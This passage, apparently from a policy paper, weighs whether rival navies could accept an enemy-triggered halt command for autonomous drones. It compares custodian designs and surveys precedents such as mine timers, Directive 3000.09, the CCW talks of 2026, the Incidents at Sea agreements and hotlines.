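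The commission confirmed four acts of disarmament by the IRA between October 2001 and September 2005, according to *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD)* in Ulster University's CAIN archive. Unionists distrusted the commission because it had no power to compel disarmament, according to the Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements. A Catholic priest and a Protestant minister watched the last act alongside the commission. A custodian for the strait could also include people whom each navy already trusts, though its members would need to agree much faster.

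The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals in a similar way. Its inspectors seal containers of nuclear material and check later whether anybody has opened them. The seals can't stop a government from opening the containers. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, covered or disabled the cameras, and expelled the inspectors. The world knew within days, but North Korea kept the material and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

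Detection is useful when the danger takes months or years to develop. It can't stop a drone battle, but it could help A know whether B had disabled its halt receivers. A custodian could seal the halt circuit in every drone and inspect a random sample each month. If the custodian found a broken seal, A would have a reason to withdraw B's key before a crisis, though no seal would reveal foil wrapped around an antenna the night before a landing. A custodian that only inspected seals wouldn't need the power to stop anyone's weapons, which might make it easier for both navies to accept.

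### How fast a custodian could decide

In the toy example, the shooting grows by a fifth every ten seconds, so it nearly triples in a minute. A duty officer in Geneva who received B's request would have to find out whether anybody had ordered the fight and whether B was planning a landing. The officer would depend on radar data from two navies that both had reasons to mislead.

The custodian could instead approve the first request immediately, investigate during the halt, and refuse any extension if it found bad faith. But then B could halt A's drones almost at will, much as it could with a broadcast. A custodian that checks carefully before approving protects A better against a landing, but it may approve a genuine request too late.

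A computer could check a few facts within seconds, such as that both fleets were firing and that no landing ships had crossed an agreed line. It might then approve a ten-minute halt and leave longer halts to people. B could still stage an exchange of fire to get a halt, so these checks would reduce abuse but not eliminate it.

### Who could hold the key

The UN has the most experience with this kind of work, but it answers to governments that may be in the fight. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a new mandate or a renewal, and several of them are building autonomous weapons. The Council also can't vote during a ten-minute battle. It took three days to respond to the Croatian attack in 1993, so it would have to authorize an operations room in advance to sign halt commands.

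The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) may be the organization that enemies trust most, but its principle of neutrality bars it from taking sides in hostilities. It often acts as an intermediary, for example in prisoner exchanges, when both sides want it to. Under the two-of-three rule, it would sometimes have to sign B's request over A's objection, and refusing to sign would also affect the battle. Although A would have agreed to the rule years earlier, its soldiers might still see the ICRC as having helped the enemy, and might keep ICRC staff away from prisoners and the wounded.

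The principle doesn't mention halt commands, so this is a matter of interpretation. It seems to rule out giving the ICRC sole authority over a halt or a deciding vote. It probably allows the ICRC to pass messages between the navies, or to hold a spare key to use only if both asked. Vouching for a hospital's digital emblem is easier to reconcile with neutrality, because the law already protects the hospital.

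A neutral state could keep a staffed operations room and would have diplomats who know both sides. But a government with a stronger navy could threaten its exports or banks. Its institutions may also be less neutral than they look. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. Many of those governments presumably thought a Swiss supplier was safe.

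A technical body set up by the two navies would avoid some of this history. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on AI chips, says it is extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all major powers would trust to enforce rules between them. It therefore proposes using secure hardware as the trusted third party. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could require approval from several independent bodies before they run, but acknowledges that outsiders would need to investigate in detail how the switches were designed and made and how the keys got into them. The navies would still have to trust somebody, but they could do the checking in peacetime.

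### Theft, threats and blame

Any custodian of a halt key would be a target. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also seize assets it had placed with an outside party, but adds that it would then have to attack the outside party and the rival at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. A halt key is easier to take than most assets because a thief can copy it without anyone noticing.

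Splitting the key, as suggested earlier, would make theft harder and could also make the custodian more reliable. If any three of five offices in different countries can sign together, and each is independently available with probability 0.9, the custodian can sign about 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single office. A threat against the custodian's government or leadership could still affect all five offices at once.

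The navies would also have to decide who pays for a bad decision. If the custodian approved a halt and A lost an island, A would want compensation. If the custodian refused a halt and a ship sank, the crew's families might sue. In Sector West, the UN's commander had said he was personally responsible for the whole sector, and Ekwall-Uebelhart and colleagues ask what that meant after the attack. The UN has immunity in national courts, but the countries that supply its staff may not. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom its peacekeepers had sent out of their base at Srebrenica in 1995.

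Few organizations would accept the job with that kind of exposure. The treaty could protect a custodian from claims over decisions made in good faith and require both navies to contribute to a fund that compensates victims. But a custodian protected this way may take less care, so the navies would probably want the right to replace it after a review.

### How the designs compare

Every design requires each navy to believe that the enemy's drones will obey. The table compares the other differences.

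| | Broadcast | Two keys | Custodian alone | Custodian and either navy | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Seconds after one officer decides | Seconds after both officers sign | Depends on how fast the custodian understands the battle | Depends on the custodian, after a navy asks | Seconds if both navies agree, otherwise depends on the custodian |
| **Resistance to abuse** | Low, since either navy can send a halt in bad faith | High, since a navy has to trick its enemy into signing | Depends entirely on the custodian | Moderate, since a navy has to fool or pressure the custodian | Moderate, for the same reason |
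| **Veto power** | Nobody | Each navy | The custodian | The custodian | Nobody alone |
| **Dependence on trust** | Each navy trusts the enemy not to misuse the halt | Each trusts the enemy to sign when nobody wanted the fight | Both trust the custodian's judgment and security | Both trust the custodian | Both trust the custodian whenever they disagree |
| **Appeal to the stronger navy** | Low, unless its crewed forces could exploit a pause | Highest, because it can refuse | Low | Low to moderate | Low, because the custodian can side with its enemy |
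| **Appeal to the weaker navy** | High, unless its drones make up for weaker crewed forces | Limited, because the winner can refuse | Moderate | High if it trusts the custodian | High if it trusts the custodian |

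## What states accept instead of an enemy-triggered halt

Governments have fielded none of these designs, but they have accepted many other measures to keep a fight from starting or spreading by accident. They put timers in mines, open hotlines, limit where weapons may operate and agree on how their ships should behave when they meet. Some of these measures let an enemy make requests or get information, but none lets an enemy's signal act directly on a weapon. The measures governments adopt are better evidence of what they want than their speeches are, although they may never have considered a shared halt.

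### Timers that make mines harmless

The sea mine was probably the first weapon in wide use that attacked without further human action. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose off the Chinese coast, and they went on killing Chinese sailors and fishermen after the war was over. The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, responded with three rules:

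- A mine without an anchor must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

Countries whose mines couldn't do this promised to convert them as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline.

A 1996 protocol on land mines set more exact limits. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. When aircraft or artillery scatter antipersonnel mines, no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. For antivehicle mines scattered in the same way, the protocol requires such features only "to the extent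 feasible".

Armies had good reasons to tolerate timers. A timer needs no receiver, so an enemy has no signal to forge or key to steal. The enemy can wait for the mines to expire but can't make them expire sooner. The owner chooses the length, within the legal maximum, and also benefits from the expiry when its own troops have to cross the minefield.

A timer would be much less useful in the strait. The shooting in the toy example grew almost fortyfold in a little over three minutes, and a timer short enough to prevent that would make patrols impossible. A limit on shots would work better. Suppose navy A divides its 100 drones into ten groups, and each group may fire five shots before an officer has to authorize more. The fleet can then fire at most 50 shots without further authorization, which would destroy about 20 of navy B's drones if each shot destroys an average of 0.4.

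But B might have no such limit and might jam the link that A's officers need to authorize more shots. An admiral who expects jamming will want a high limit, which does little to contain an accident.

### What current rules require

Rules on deactivating autonomous weapons deal almost entirely with own-side recall and self-deactivation. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023. Besides the requirement to end an engagement or seek operator input when a weapon can't stay within its limits, it contains three provisions that matter for a halt:

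- Operators must have clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off.
- The Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", where those systems use AI.
- Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyberattack, in keeping with the harm that interference by unauthorized people could do.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for states to have safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

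"Unintended behavior" may not cover the battle in the strait, where only the first shot is a mistake. An officer watching only A's drones might see no reason to deactivate any of them.

The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), says states should ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. The "and/or" would let a state build a weapon that nobody can recall, provided that the weapon eventually disables or destroys itself. The draft also calls for limits on the types of targets, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.

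The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The December draft is therefore an unreliable guide to the final wording on deactivation. The group replaced the draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", which Greece accepted although it preferred the earlier phrase, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said it did not take the new wording to mean constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript.

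Neither the directive, the declaration nor the December draft mentions a signal from an adversary. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, didn't mention one either when he summarized the final report for delegates the following week. None of the three texts forbids a shared halt, but the directive's protections against unauthorized interference show how far current practice is from giving an enemy access.

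The final report also leaves open which machines a halt would have to reach. It defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and launchers, the components involved may change from one attack to the next. If one drone spots a ship, a computer ashore selects it as the target and a second drone fires, two navies would have to decide which of the three needs a halt receiver. The drone that fires seems the natural choice, since blocking it is enough to stop the attack.

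### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report, and many wanted a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a draft a year sooner. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

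The conference needed full consensus and ran into the early hours of 21 November. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the 128 countries in the CCW agreed to start "the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate". The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a weaker agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding.

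Russia had said in September that it accepted that people should control these weapons, but it wanted each state to decide how and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. A government that won't let a treaty decide how it controls its weapons is unlikely to let an enemy control them, even for half an hour.

Still, the conference isn't a direct test of whether states would accept a shared halt. Two rivals could agree on one without the consent of the other 126 members, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to prevent collisions between their navies.

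### Rules for ships that meet

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, a day before the ABM Treaty. For years, their warships had been cutting across each other's paths and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, ships had to stay well clear of each other and avoid maneuvering through the other side's formations. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They had to use agreed signals to show what they were doing and intended to do. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints.

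Collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not stop, according to CNAS. Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

The agreement required ships to exchange signals, as a shared halt would, but a captain who read a signal from the other side remained in command. If he ignored it, the enemy could complain through diplomatic channels. States therefore gave up little by joining, but they could also break the agreement easily.

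The rules fit uncrewed craft badly. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, causing it to crash. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the fighter's conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. CNAS doubts that better rules would have prevented the collision, because the Russian pilot was interfering on purpose.

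The United States and China have similar gaps in their agreements. According to Shugart, their 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at people but doesn't address blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed would fill gaps like these. Each navy would program its drones to follow the rules instead of training captains to follow them. The two navies in the strait might agree, for example, that drones must stay at least two kilometers from crewed ships and broadcast a warning before turning toward one. A drone kept at that distance might never have misclassified the patrol boat's turn as an attack.

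Once a drone has fired, however, the outcome depends on how strongly each fleet is set to return fire. CNAS separates behavior that a rival can check from behavior it can't, and these settings belong in the second group. A navy can observe a drone's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, but it can't readily tell whether the drone is autonomous or how its owner has programmed it to respond to an attack. Encounter rules can therefore make a first shot less likely, but they do little to limit the battle that follows.

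### Adopting rules without China

CNAS tested its proposed rules for uncrewed craft in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an imaginary crisis. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who works with CNAS, says exercises of this kind suggest that such rules may not work in a full-blown crisis. Governments might set the rules aside because destroying a drone puts pressure on an enemy without killing anyone, which gives leaders an option between doing nothing and attacking a crewed ship.

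This finding complicates the case for a shared halt. If leaders would rather lose drones than lives, they may be content to let the drones fight. If a command stopped only the drones, leaders could turn to crewed ships to apply pressure.

CNAS nonetheless recommends that the United States adopt rules for its uncrewed craft even if China doesn't, preferably together with allies, while keeping the right to suspend them at any time. Washington could then seek small changes to its existing agreements with Beijing, and broader ones later. One reason is that the first country to describe a problem often shapes how others see it. If several respected navies treat a rule as good practice, a navy that refuses to follow it starts to look irresponsible. Shugart warns that an American initiative could also make China more suspicious.

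A state can adopt these rules first because it loses little if the other side ignores them. The United States gives up some intelligence by keeping its drones clear of Chinese ships, but it could lose a battle if its drones obeyed a Chinese halt signal while Chinese drones obeyed no such signal. This difference probably explains states' choices better than a general dislike of limits does. States accept measures that don't leave them badly exposed if the enemy cheats, and much of a shared halt's value depends on the enemy obeying it too.

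### Hotlines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours. The two governments agreed on a direct link the next year. It carried written messages, and neither side had to act on them. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that aircraft from a nearby carrier were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the Arab-Israeli war.

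A hotline can help two states coordinate their recalls if someone answers and both leaders want to stop. The United States and China have a poor record on the first condition. CNAS reports that China has frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seems to regard them as a reward for less hostile behavior. In December 2023, the two countries' military leaders spoke for the first time in over a year.

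Shugart adds that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk of an incident to discourage American operations near China. A government that uses the danger of accidents as a deterrent has a reason to refuse anything that would make accidents less dangerous, including a shared halt. It might reconsider if it came to fear the accidents more than it valued the deterrent.

### Steps toward a shared halt, or substitutes for one

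These measures could be the first steps toward a shared halt. CNAS notes that confidence-building agreements often start with easy matters and expand as the parties learn to cooperate. Navies that agreed on radio frequencies and standard signals for drones would already have much of the equipment for receiving a halt. If they also followed the rules on deactivation, their drones would have a way to stop. The navies would still have to let the drones accept the enemy's key.

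An enemy-triggered halt is a much larger step than the measures states accept instead, because it is the only one that gives the enemy authority over a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, promised in 1971 to try to destroy their own stray missiles, and agreed on rules for encounters at sea in 1972. They later improved the hotline and extended the naval rules, but never publicly adopted a command that either could send to the other's weapons. Neither had large fleets of autonomous weapons, so this history can't settle whether states would accept such a command, but its absence after half a century suggests that the smaller measures don't easily lead to it.

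The measures also weaken the case for a shared halt whenever they work. In the earlier adoption test, the expected benefit of a halt was 2.5, and a government could tolerate a 5 percent chance of a harmful halt that did 50 of damage. Suppose encounter rules halve the chance of a battle, from 0.05 to 0.025, and limits on shots halve the loss, from 100 to 50. The benefit falls to

0.025 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.625

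and the tolerable chance of a harmful halt falls to 1.25 percent. Reusing the drones' existing radios would save money, but the calculation already treats the system as free. A government that had made its drones safer would thus need to trust its enemy four times as much before a shared halt was worth building.

This argument holds only if the substitutes work, and the evidence that they do is mixed. India and China had agreements restricting military forces along their border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there in 2020. The troops used fists and clubs instead of guns, though, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths. Limits that governments adopt before a fight can evidently reduce the damage even when they don't prevent the fight. But cooperation along the border has continued to break down since then, and some Indians think both sides now regularly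 violate the agreements.

On balance, the second reading seems more accurate. Governments appear to want fewer and smaller accidents, and they have found ways to pursue both while keeping sole command of their weapons.

### The fight these measures would miss

Suppose the two fleets in the strait have already started shooting. The rules for encounters have failed, and the drones can stay in the air for another hour. Each navy set a high limit on shots because it expected jamming. Both governments want to stop, but each is afraid to recall its drones first, and by the time they agree on a joint recall over the hotline, most of the drones will be gone.

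None of the usual measures covers this case well. Lowering the limit on shots would help, but a navy that does so alone takes the same risk as one that stops first. It might reasonably refuse that risk but still accept a command that stopped both fleets at once.

The case for a shared halt is narrow because it depends on several conditions holding at once. If the only problem is that A's signal can't reach its drones, B can relay a recall that A has signed. If there is time for a telephone call, the two governments can agree to recall their drones at the same time. A shared halt adds most when the fighting is too fast for that call and both sides would like to stop but neither dares to do so alone.
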